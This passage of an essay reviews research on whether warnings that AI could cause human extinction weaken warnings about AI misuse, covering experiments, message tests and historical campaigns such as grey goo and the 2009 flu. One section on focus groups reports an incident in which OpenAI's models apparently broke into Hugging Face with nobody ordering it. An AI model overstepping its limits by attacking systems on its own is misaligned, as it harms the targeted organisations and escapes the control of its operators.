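Most of the studies were about health, and over half used university students. Tannenbaum and colleagues included only experiments, and acknowledged that real campaigns might work differently. People may also change their attitudes without changing their behavior. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* covers 54 articles, only one of which measured whether people got vaccinated. That study found no difference in tetanus vaccination between people who saw a frightening flipchart and people who saw an ordinary one. Above all, the meta-analysis measured how a frightening message changed people's response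 to that message's own subject. A smoker might accept a warning about lung cancer and still trust the health department's next message less.

### Radicals help moderates through their tactics

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested how one group affects people's response to another. The 2,772 participants in two online experiments read about one campaigning group and then about a moderate one, whose description never changed. The first group had either a moderate or a radical agenda and used either moderate or radical tactics. In the climate experiment, it wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. It either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or damaged companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars.

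Radical tactics greatly reduced support for the group that used them, but they raised support for the moderate group by about a seventh of a standard deviation in both experiments. The moderate group looked less radical by comparison, and people identified with it more. A radical agenda also made the group that held it less popular, but it had no significant effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment.

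The distinction matters for AI because most people who warn of extinction have a radical agenda but conventional tactics. MIRI, for example, seeks a ban on superintelligence by publishing books and talking to politicians. Judging by these results, its demands would neither help nor hurt a security agency that wants money to protect hospitals.

Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which Simpson and colleagues thought made a favorable contrast more likely. If more time passed between the two readings, people might remember only that climate activists throw stones. The experiments don't show what happens when one speaker takes both positions, and they measured support for campaigners, not belief in their warnings.

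### Four older campaigns

Past campaigns can show what happened to a nearer warning after an extreme one had circulated for years, though each campaign happened only once. They directly test whether one warning affects the credibility of another only if the same speakers gave both. Health authorities did this during the 2009 flu pandemic, as did the astronomer Carl Sagan in the nuclear debate of 1983. American officials warned of both catastrophic and ordinary hacking, but both warnings concern misuse. In nanotechnology, the extreme and nearer warnings came mostly from different people.

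**Grey goo and nanoparticles.** In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler imagined molecular machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. He warned that if these replicators got loose they could destroy the living world within days, a scenario known as "grey goo." Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, raised the same fear in *Wired* magazine in 2000. By then companies were selling sunscreens and other products containing nanoparticles, and toxicologists were asking whether these particles could enter the lungs and cells in ways that larger ones could not.

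The two warnings about nanotechnology closely resemble the pair in AI. Drexler's grey goo warning was about a technology that escapes control, and the toxicologists' warning was about harm from products already on sale. But the toxicologists were not warning about misuse, and most of them had never said anything about grey goo, so a listener who thought Drexler was a crank had no reason to distrust them.

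Newspapers still confused the two subjects. In 2003, British papers reported that Prince Charles feared grey goo. He protested the next year that he had never used the expression, and that self-replicating robots belonged in science fiction. He wanted people to be careful with novel materials. The episode illustrates a kind of spillover that does not depend on credibility, in which journalists turn a moderate warning into an extreme one because it makes a better headline.

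In July 2004, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published a report on nanotechnology that the British government had requested. It covered self-replicating machines in an annex. The working group had seen no evidence that such machines were possible, or that mainstream scientists were trying to make them. It paid much more attention to nanoparticles. It recommended that regulators treat them as new chemicals even when the same substance was already approved in bulk, and that industry avoid releasing them into the environment as far as possible until scientists knew more.

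Drexler had changed his emphasis a few weeks earlier. In a paper with Chris Phoenix, he argued that factories based on molecular machines would not need free-roaming replicators, so a runaway accident was unlikely. They were more worried that people would deliberately use the technology to make weapons. Drexler told *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo."

By then the association had damaged his own program. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, told him in a published exchange in 2003, "You and people around you have scared our children." Smalley also denied that Drexler's machines could work, so it is hard to separate anger at the warning from disagreement about the science. That year Congress passed a law to fund nanotechnology research. A draft had called for a study of molecular manufacturing, Drexler's subject, but the final text replaced it with a study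 of molecular self-assembly, a more conventional branch of chemistry.

The warning about particles did better. US federal spending on the health and environmental effects of nanotechnology rose from about $35 million in 2005 to about $90 million in 2010. In 2009 the European Union passed a rule requiring cosmetics makers to label nanomaterials in their ingredient lists. Grey goo may have drawn some of the attention, but a simpler explanation is that scientists and companies had just watched Europeans reject genetically modified crops and wanted to deal with safety before the public turned against nanotechnology. The public was hardly involved. In a survey for the 2004 report, only 29% of British respondents had heard of nanotechnology.

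The case therefore suggests that an extreme warning can discredit its author without discrediting other people's warnings about the same field. It is less informative about what would have happened if Drexler had also been the leading expert on nearer risks, such as those from sunscreen.

When a new strain of H1N1 influenza spread from North America in April 2009, Margaret Chan, the head of the World Health Organization (WHO), said that "all of humanity" is under threat during a pandemic. The WHO declared a pandemic in June, although Chan said then that she expected it to be moderate. British officials published a planning scenario with up to 65,000 deaths, but 457 people died, according to an official review the next year. France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine and vaccinated fewer than one person in ten.

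In 2010, a committee of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human-rights body, complained of wasted public money and unjustified fear. The *BMJ*, a British medical journal, reported that drug companies had paid some of the experts who wrote WHO guidance on stockpiling drugs. Critics also noticed that the WHO had edited its website's description of pandemics to remove a reference to enormous numbers of deaths. In 2011, an independent review led by Harvey Fineberg found no evidence of wrongdoing but criticized the WHO for keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret.

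The same authorities then gave a nearer, more familiar warning, that old and sick people should get their yearly flu shot. In France, coverage among the people it was meant for fell from about 60% in the winter of 2009–10 to about 52% the next winter, and did not recover in the following years. Patrick Peretti-Watel and colleagues found that the share of French adults with an unfavorable view of vaccination in general rose from 8.5% in 2005 to 38.2% in 2010. About half of those adults objected only to the pandemic vaccine, but the share opposed to other vaccines had still more than doubled.

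This is the best evidence in the four cases that one overblown warning can weaken another from the same source, but Britain is a counterexample. British officials had issued an even more alarming number, and their pandemic was just as mild by comparison. Yet about 72% of people aged 65 and over in England got the seasonal shot in 2009–10, and about 73% got it the next winter.

Factors other than the false alarm must have mattered in France. The government had set up mass vaccination centers and largely left out family doctors, many of whom resented it. People worried that manufacturers had rushed the vaccine. A scandal over Mediator, a diabetes drug that had killed hundreds of people, also broke in late 2010 and damaged trust in the drug regulator. In Britain, family doctors gave most of the pandemic shots, as they did for seasonal flu. A failed forecast may do the most harm where people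 have other reasons to distrust the speaker, or where no one they trust repeats the nearer warning.

The charge of exaggeration was also only partly fair. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths worldwide from the 2009 H1N1 flu, but in 2012 researchers estimated that it had killed between 152,000 and 575,000 people in its first year, with the young hit unusually hard. Most of the audience never heard the later estimate, and audiences judge false alarms by what they can see at the time.

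The criticism may also have affected the WHO. In 2014 it did not declare an international emergency over Ebola until August, months after the virus had begun to spread in West Africa. Some observers blamed the delay on the memory of 2009. In internal emails that the Associated Press obtained, officials gave other reasons, including fear of angering the affected countries and damaging their economies. If the observers were right, a false alarm can lead to deaths by making an organization reluctant to warn again, even when its audience would have listened.

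The flu case resembles AI in who gives the warnings, but its two dangers are more alike. The response to both pandemic and seasonal flu is to vaccinate the same people. An extinction warning about AI and a warning about hacked hospitals have less in common, so Breznitz's finding about similar threats would predict less damage to credibility.

**Nuclear war in 1983.** On 20 November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, ABC's television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. In the panel discussion ABC aired afterward, Sagan told viewers that a real nuclear war would be worse than what they had just seen. Three weeks before the film, he and other scientists had announced that smoke from burning cities could block out the sun and chill the continents, an effect they called nuclear winter. In December they published their calculations in *Science*, alongside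 a paper in which Sagan and a group of biologists wrote that they could not rule out human extinction.

Doctors and scientists had for years given the nearer warning that a single bomb on one city would kill hundreds of thousands of people and leave the survivors without hospitals. There is no sign that talk of extinction made anyone doubt that warning. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, one of the groups that had spread it, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985.

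Political leaders listened too. President Reagan saw the film before the public did and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed." In a February 1985 interview, he cited scientists' fears about the climate when he said that nobody could win a nuclear war. He and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty in 1987 to destroy a whole class of missiles, and Gorbachev later said the research on nuclear winter had influenced him.

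The extreme warning may deserve only limited credit. Reagan had hated nuclear weapons long before 1983, and Gorbachev's economy could not support the arms race. Hundreds of thousands of people had already marched in New York in June 1982 for a nuclear weapons freeze, and polls taken just before and after the film found little change in Americans' opinions on arms and defense. The film and the research may have given politicians a vivid reason for what they already wanted to do.

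Nuclear winter also went through something like a false alarm. In 1986 two climate scientists, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, published results from a more detailed model and concluded that the cooling would be much milder than first predicted and that extinction was very unlikely. In early 1991 Sagan warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might disrupt the climate and harvests of South Asia. The smoke stayed too low to have that effect, the harvests were fine, and Sagan later listed the forecast among his mistakes. His critics have cited it ever since as a reason to doubt nuclear winter, but hardly anyone treats it as a reason to doubt that nuclear bombs kill people.

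This looks like a success for speakers who give both warnings, but as Trippenbach and his co-authors point out, their audience already knew about Hiroshima. Listeners could reject Sagan's climate model and still fear the bomb for the same reasons as before, whereas many people who hear about AI-assisted bioweapons have only the word of experts and companies. Cyberattacks fall in between, since victims can describe them.

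**Cyber Pearl Harbor.** Winn Schwartau, a security writer, warned Congress of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" in 1991, and officials repeated the comparison for more than two decades. In the best-known example, in October 2012, Defense Secretary Leon Panetta said attackers could derail trains, poison water supplies and shut down much of the power grid. He wanted Congress to pass a cybersecurity bill, but the next month it fell short of the 60 votes needed to proceed in the Senate.

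No attack has yet matched Panetta's description, but ordinary hacking got much worse in the meantime. Hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours in December 2015. In 2017 the Russian malware NotPetya caused damage that the White House estimated at $10 billion. By 2015 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, was telling Congress to expect a steady series of low- to moderate-level attacks rather than a "cyber Armageddon."

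Warnings that compared cyberattacks to Pearl Harbor became tiresome without any mention of rogue machines. Security professionals came to treat the comparison as a joke. One of them, Cris Thomas, ran a website that counted power failures caused by squirrels and other animals, which outnumbered those caused by hackers by hundreds to one. Critics who want AI companies to talk about cyberattacks instead of extinction should expect some of the same ridicule if the companies keep warning that catastrophic attacks are imminent.

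Specialists seem to have grown tired of a phrase that still frightened most of the public. In a 2021 Gallup poll, 82% of Americans called cyberterrorism a critical threat, a higher share than for any other threat on the list. The bill's failure also does not prove that senators had stopped believing the warnings, since the US Chamber of Commerce had campaigned against it as a burden on business.

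Even when people believe a warning, practical obstacles may keep them from acting on it. In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 health trusts. Britain's National Audit Office found that the health service's digital agency had sent alerts in March and April telling organizations to install the patch that would have stopped it. But hospitals had old equipment, small budgets and machines they could not easily switch off. A comparison of responses to misuse warnings before and after a famous extinction warning would have to account for this kind of neglect, which existed before that warning too.

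### When preparation hides the danger

A predicted harm may not happen because the warning was wrong or because people acted on it. In 2026 officials in Wellington, New Zealand, told residents of coastal properties to evacuate before an extreme swell. Hundreds left, the damage was limited, and people asked whether the officials had overreacted. *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (Eaves, Dyer and Renwick, 2026) points out that sensible precaution can look just like overreaction when the harm is avoided or turns out smaller than forecast. It recommends that agencies publish reviews after the event, explaining what they knew and why they acted.

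The Year 2000 computer bug is the standard example of a disputed false alarm. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting software that stored years as two digits, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax. Skeptics pointed to countries such as Italy, which had done much less and also had few failures. Defenders of the spending answered that software companies had sent their corrections to customers everywhere, and that less prepared countries depended less on computers.

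The explanation fits some of the four campaigns better than others. Nobody came close to building the replicators that grey goo would have required, so there was no disaster to prevent. Preparation doesn't explain why the 2009 pandemic was mild either. In many countries the vaccine became widely available only after the main wave had peaked, older people had some immunity from earlier strains, and the virus was less deadly than planners had feared. Better defenses may have prevented some attacks on power grids, but foreign governments also had good reason not to start a war. Fear of the consequences is probably one reason nobody has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, and few people think the absence of nuclear war discredits those who warned about it.

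Eaves and colleagues also dispute that repeated alarms wear people out. In April 2026 a New Zealand mayor refused to join neighboring councils in declaring an emergency before a cyclone and suggested the country was becoming "woke" about such declarations. Eaves and colleagues call this "institutional trust fatigue." When people already distrust the authorities, a warning becomes one more thing to argue about, whether or not earlier warnings came true. That description fits the 2009 pandemic better in France than in Britain.

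In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model, for fear of misuse, and people still disagree about whether this was prudence or a false alarm. A company that believes its safeguards prevented an attack would need to show what someone could have done without them, for instance by letting outsiders test the unprotected model. Otherwise, audiences will see only that the company predicted an attack that didn't happen.

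## Survey experiments and message tests on AI warnings

Since 2024, researchers have run experiments on AI warnings, so the argument no longer has to rest on research about tornadoes and flu shots. Most of these experiments only compare warnings to see which works best, but a few bear on spillover, where hearing one warning changes how people receive another.

### Doomsday headlines and everyday harms

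*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) comes closest to a direct test. It reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, recruited participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and nobody took part twice.

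Hoes and Gilardi had participants read either no headlines or one of three sets of five headlines, each with its opening lines. One set presented AI as a catastrophic risk, another covered harms it causes now, and the third covered its benefits. To keep the tone consistent across the sets, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

Everyone then rated statements about AI. In Study 1, in February 2024, 3,000 Americans rated how likely AI was to cause "or be capable of causing" various harms. Hoes and Gilardi realized that this question might mix up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. So in Study 2, in May, they had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons rate separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In Study 3, in June, 4,800 Americans rated capability, likelihood and impact.

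The table shows how much higher or lower the average rating was among people who read the catastrophic headlines than among people who read none. P is the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Testing that many is likely to produce some differences by chance, so they also report a P adjusted for the number of tests.

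| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing a catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | below 0.01 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
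| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.01 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Ratings for immediate harms also rose in six of seven estimates, but only one of those increases, in Study 1, is clearly distinguishable from chance, and it was smaller when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question four months later.

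The remaining estimate, from Study 2, is the best evidence for the critics. People who had read about catastrophe thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points out of ten (adjusted P = 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff). A plausible explanation is that a biased hiring program seems minor compared with the end of humanity. The same people rated immediate harms as somewhat more likely, if anything, so the drop doesn't seem to come from doubting that these harms will happen.

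The drop did not recur in Study 3. The P value there implies that the true change in perceived impact was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so a fall of 0.42 among Americans is unlikely, though a smaller one is possible. The effect could also be confined to Britain, since half the participants in Study 2 were British and none in Study 3 were.

In Study 3, every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. They rated the two about equal in impact. Hoes and Gilardi concluded that worries about alarmist coverage may be exaggerated. Their title is firmer than Hoes's summary in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, and the summary fits the table better. In it, she says that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at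 the expense of attention to present problems.

Factor analysis looks for a few underlying attitudes that would explain many survey answers. In Hoes and Gilardi's data, answers about existential risks and answers about immediate risks reflected two distinct attitudes. Clearer Thinking, a website that publishes research and tools on reasoning, asked about 16 AI concerns and found that one general level of worry accounted for about half the variation. People who worry about one AI harm apparently tend to worry about others. This counts against the idea that such worries compete, though each person's capacity for worry could still be limited if some people have more of it than others.

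### What the headlines could not test

The immediate harms that Hoes and Gilardi emphasize are bias, misinformation and job losses. Misinformation is often misuse, as is deepfake pornography, which they also mention, but bias and job losses usually are not. Because none of these harms is a cyberattack, ratings of them don't show how a story about AI escaping human control would affect warnings about cybercrime. The story might make a criminal break-in easier to imagine, or it might make the criminals seem trivial.

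Participants also read five headlines once and answered questions immediately afterward, but a false-alarm effect can develop only after predictions have had time to fail. In early 2024 the public had been hearing extinction warnings for about a year. People who have heard these warnings for more than three years, including some with specific dates, may react differently.

The credibility claim concerns how much an audience trusts the same speaker's next warning, on a subject where it has little other information. Hoes and Gilardi did not test this, which is the most serious gap in their study. Their headlines read like newspaper copy, and they did not vary who gave the warning. Participants saw no second warning and only rated harms that most of them had already heard of. Someone could decide that newspapers exaggerate about AI and still believe that hiring software is biased, because that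 belief came from another source.

These are reasons to be cautious about the result, but it does count against crowding out. If hearing about extinction used up people's attention or pushed nearer harms out of their minds, the headlines should have lowered the ratings whoever the speaker was, and they mostly didn't. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI systems as human, also says the experiments weigh against a simple story in which individuals get distracted, but it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review sets the experiments beside work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Both could be right, because a ministry can neglect a problem that voters still worry about.

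### Longer warnings

Five headlines give readers little exposure to a message, and a May 2024 experiment used a longer text. Researchers gave about 3,000 American adults a short definition of AI, and some then read a mock news article of about 400 words on either AI's benefits or its risks. The article on risks covered jobs, health care, policing, education and daily life, and it warned of serious errors, unfeeling robots and surveillance.

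The article on risks had large effects for so short a text. On seven-point scales, it lowered readers' expectations of AI's effect on society by 0.80 points and their support for developing AI further by 0.67, and it raised their support for federal regulation by 0.21. The article on benefits moved opinion the other way by about half as much or less, and it did not reduce support for regulation.

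The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but they could not do the same for people who had no article to read. The groups may therefore have differed in patience as well as in what they read, which could explain some of the effect.

The article on AI risks also changed what readers thought of science as a whole. They shifted slightly, by 0.22 points, away from saying that science overcomes problems and toward saying that it creates new ones. They also agreed more strongly that scientists should understand the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications. But the question about problems concerned what science does, and a person can think science creates problems while trusting scientists to report them honestly. The article was also mostly about everyday harms, so the shift can't be an effect specific to warnings about extinction.

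A one-sentence warning has a much smaller effect. In an experiment that Bingaman and colleagues published in 2021, some Americans read that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity." Of these, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who did not read the warning.

Advocates are more likely to have seen advice from the FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to talk about social problems. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) draws on three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults, as well as interviews and group discussions. In the experiments, participants read either a short message, for at least 30 seconds, or no message, and then answered questions that the researchers combined into 100-point scales. Based on this research, FrameWorks recommends that advocates move away from stories of inevitable harm and explain how people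 can design AI to reduce bias.

This isn't evidence against extinction warnings, because the messages in the surveys explained what AI is and how it can be biased. Some compared AI to an amplifier of society's prejudices. The surveys ran from July 2022 to March 2023, so they can't show how people respond to the open letter calling for a pause, which came out that March, or to the later one-sentence statement on extinction.

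A smaller part of the project, a pilot survey of 250 people, is more relevant. Some of those who defined AI in their own words described it as a sentient, autonomous entity. So at least some of the public thought of AI the way loss-of-control warnings portray it, without campaigners prompting them. Reading one sentence that described AI as a computer process for identifying patterns in large amounts of data made people less likely to think of it as sentient and autonomous.

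### A book talk at Harvard

In a pilot study that Wilson described on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, participants read a three-minute explanation of superintelligence. Afterward, 52% said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56% said they were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. Participants judged for themselves how much their views had changed, and people who have just read a researcher's material tend to give the answers they think the researcher wants.

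Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked attendees the same questions before and after an evening event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of his book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, including that language models learn from human writing and so may be better placed than other kinds of AI to understand what people value. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

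Eighty-nine people answered both surveys. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, if companies develop it largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

Newcomers to the subject were the most likely to change their estimates. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, about a fifth raised theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered them, but ten people are too few to draw any conclusion from.

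Extinction warnings can therefore persuade people who come to listen. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of the study's weaknesses themselves. Attendees had chosen to hear a talk with an alarming title, and some may have felt that a higher number was the expected answer. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second. If those who disagreed with Soares were more likely to leave early, the true rise was smaller. The study had no comparison group, and Soares, one of its two authors, gave the talk.

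The survey also didn't ask whether people trusted Soares more or less, or what they thought about misuse. Even if it had, it would have been unlikely to find a loss of credibility at a Harvard book talk. A warning does less harm to its speaker's credibility among listeners who already find it plausible, and the typical attendee arrived in the 40% to 60% range. Any loss would be among people who saw the title and chose not to attend.

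### Which message wins

Trippenbach and colleagues used maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff) to study which messages campaigners should use. Working with Blue State, a campaign agency, they surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They had written 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

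Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling. The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

MaxDiff makes people choose the most and least compelling of the messages they see. If they rated messages from one to ten instead, many would give everything an eight, which makes the messages hard to compare. The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people chose it as least compelling from the number of times they chose it as most compelling, then divide by the number of times they saw it. In a survey of this size, each message appears about 3,500 times, so one chosen as most compelling 1,100 times and least compelling 750 times would score about 0.10. A score of zero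 means that people chose the message as most and least compelling equally often.

Messages about jobs ranked first and those about children second. The three messages about children also varied least in performance. Messages about weapons did modestly well and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that world events helped these messages. Respondents were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling than as most compelling, and existential risk scored lowest. It ranked last or second to last in most groups and did best among 18- to 24-year-olds, who ranked it fourth of six.

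A warning about weapons did better than a warning about extinction, though people most wanted to hear about other themes. Weapons were the theme closest to misuse. No theme covered cyberattacks, and a message about them might have done better or worse.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a post by a technology entrepreneur on the forum LessWrong, describes a randomized trial that found a similar result by another method. Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements, ran the trial in March 2026 and measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about various AI harms. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

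The entrepreneur concludes from such results that campaigners should lead with nearer harms. Extinction ranked last in two countries using two different methods, so this is probably good advice for someone who wants signatures. The rest of the ranking is less stable and depends on which messages were tested. Jobs ranked first in America and well behind the environment in Britain, but the American test had no environmental theme.

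The results are also compatible with the Harvard evening. Soares had an hour with people who wanted to hear him, and he changed their probability estimates. A campaign message has only a sentence or two to make its reader want to act. Someone could raise their estimate of the chance of extinction from 50% to 70% and still sign a petition about a nearby data center.

### Losing a contest is not the same as doing damage

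A low score for extinction messages is not enough to show that they undermine misuse warnings. Suppose an extinction leaflet persuades one person in ten to act, and a leaflet about AI-made weapons persuades three in ten. A campaigner who can hand out only one should choose the weapons leaflet. But the extinction leaflet undermines the weapons leaflet only if handing out both reduces the share of people the weapons leaflet persuades, say from three in ten to two.

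MaxDiff can't detect that change. Its scores are relative, so a message's score falls when testers add a stronger competitor to the list, even if people find the message as compelling as before. The American test also had no unexposed comparison group. If the computer picked four of the 18 messages at random, and three of the 18 were about existential risk, then about 55% of questions would have included at least one of those three. By the third question, roughly nine in ten people would have read one, so any effect on their opinion of the weapons messages would have reached nearly everyone.

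Trippenbach and colleagues nevertheless say that trying to build a popular movement around catastrophic risks would probably be difficult "or even counterproductive." Their test supports only the claim that it would be difficult. They also acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that the psychological barriers they describe operate in the case of AI.

Their one argument about spillover runs in the opposite direction. They hope that public anger over nearer harms, such as chatbots that encourage suicide, will produce laws that also reduce catastrophic risk. Testing models before release and hiring independent auditors would help with both. They warn that politicians might instead settle for age limits on chatbots and consider the matter closed. The message test provides no evidence for or against this theory about legislation.

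### Executives fail to persuade, and an incident succeeds

Engagious, an American focus-group firm, came closer to addressing the question of who is speaking. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of research, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script, so researchers can see which sentences win them over and which lose them.

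The script began with familiar complaints about AI, such as lost jobs and harm to children, and moved on to catastrophes. Engagious had expected that starting with problems people already cared about would make the more extreme warning more credible. In July it also told listeners to worry because the people who run the companies were worried, naming Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

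While Engagious was rewriting the script, the full extent of the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models became public. For the August round, the firm replaced the three executives with a plain account of the incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. The firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect." Dangers that people had dismissed as fearmongering in July now seemed plausible.

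The July result is what we would expect if conservatives suspected the speakers' motives, since they were unmoved by statements from three men who sell the technology. The August result suggests that this distrust does not extend to a concrete event described by someone else. The August participants seem to have treated the story as evidence without checking it themselves.

The Hugging Face account, a loss-of-control story in which nobody ordered the attack, may also have made warnings about deliberate misuse more believable. The "future problems" in the script included people using AI to cause catastrophic harm or gain power over others, as well as AI becoming a threat by itself. Engagious reports on these problems together, so it isn't possible to tell whether the misuse warnings gained as much as the one about AI acting alone.

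The comparison between July and August is also less controlled than an experiment. Engagious changed other parts of the script between the two rounds. It dropped the argument that AI makes people dumber, which had failed because users did not think it was making *them* dumber, and added the argument that AI is dehumanizing. It admitted that the risks sounded like science fiction, and participants responded by naming films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*. The focus groups were small, and participants were not randomly assigned to hear about executives or about Hugging Face. News about AI may also have changed attitudes between July and August.

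The finding that matters most for policy came from the July round. Participants supported six specific measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe:

- the Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks;
- AI companies would have to report incidents of concern;
- companies would need a way to switch off their AI in a crisis;
- the United States would tighten export controls on AI chips;
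- states could pass their own safety laws if Congress did nothing;
- citizens would have more say over data centers.

Most of these measures would help against hackers as well as runaway AI. If people will support incident reporting without believing that AI might kill everyone, its advocates gain little by insisting on extinction. But at least in that room, rejecting catastrophic warnings from Altman and Amodei did not stop conservatives from supporting measures that protect against misuse. They still wanted the two executives' companies to report break-ins.

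Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly, and preferred specific rules to "more regulation," because they mistrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that officials could enforce them. Dial tests in Britain gave a compatible result. According to *UK Compass*, the most persuasive of five policy messages identified the people responsible and the decision they faced, then explained the stakes and proposed a remedy. This fits Tannenbaum and colleagues' finding that frightening messages work better when they offer people something to do. An extinction warning may work better if it ends by proposing a specific rule, but none of these tests isolates that effect.

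### Who runs the tests

Many of these testers are trying to persuade the public. Soares is the president of MIRI and was promoting a book. Seismic, the foundation behind the October 2025 test, wants people to demand regulation. Engagious set out to find arguments for safety rules and reported that it had found a "compelling narrative." It said the opposing script it tested, on the benefits of AI, contained "a wide variety of weak arguments." Since the same firm tested both scripts, those arguments may have seemed weak partly because of how the script was written.

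Social Change Lab promised evidence that "AI safety campaigners/advocates and funders can use immediately" in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, its proposal on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects directly. It also offered to consult for advocacy groups on messaging. The proposal included interviews with movement leaders and a study of past campaigns against technologies such as nuclear power, so the group intended to study more than leaflets.

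Researchers with an interest in the outcome can still be right, and some of their results are inconvenient for them. Trippenbach and colleagues want governments to prevent human extinction, but they concluded that talking about extinction is the worst way to get the public's help. They note that others in AI safety will find this counterintuitive, because warnings of mortal danger are what first motivated them. Their willingness to report a result their allies would rather not hear is some reason to believe them.

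Advocacy has its larger effect on which questions people ask. A campaigner deciding what to say next will test messages against each other. She has little reason to pay for a study of whether last year's message weakened this year's, since she can't take the earlier one back.

A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could show everyone the same warning about AI-assisted hacking from a named speaker. Before reading it, some people would read an extinction warning from the same speaker, some an extinction warning from someone else, and some the same speaker's warning about another kind of misuse, such as AI-made weapons. Everyone would then rate how much they believed the hacking warning and how much they trusted the speaker. If belief fell only when the same person gave both warnings, and fell more after the extinction warning than after the weapons warning, that would support the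 critics' claim that emphasizing autonomous AI risk makes a speaker's misuse warnings less credible.

The number of participants needed depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. In the invented example about trust, belief in a cyber threat after the warning was 36% with an extinction warning beforehand and 53% without one. If a real experiment produced a difference that large, about 130 people in each of two groups would usually be enough to detect it. Detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation, a small but not unusual effect in this kind of research, would take about 1,600 people in each group. Testing whether an effect of that size depends on the speaker would take four groups of about 3,100, or some 12,500 people in total, slightly more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

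Even that would measure only participants' reactions within minutes. To see whether people who issue warnings develop a reputation for false alarms, researchers would have to survey the same participants again months later, after some of the predictions had come true or failed, and many would drop out.

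## What opinion polls show about the two risks

Opinion polls show what people believe after more than three years of extinction warnings from scientists, campaigners and chief executives, whereas an experiment shows how a few headlines affect readers within minutes. Most Americans worry that people will use AI to do harm, so the extinction warnings have not thoroughly discredited warnings about misuse. Polls can't show whether Americans would worry even more if nobody had ever mentioned extinction.

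### People with AI, or AI by itself

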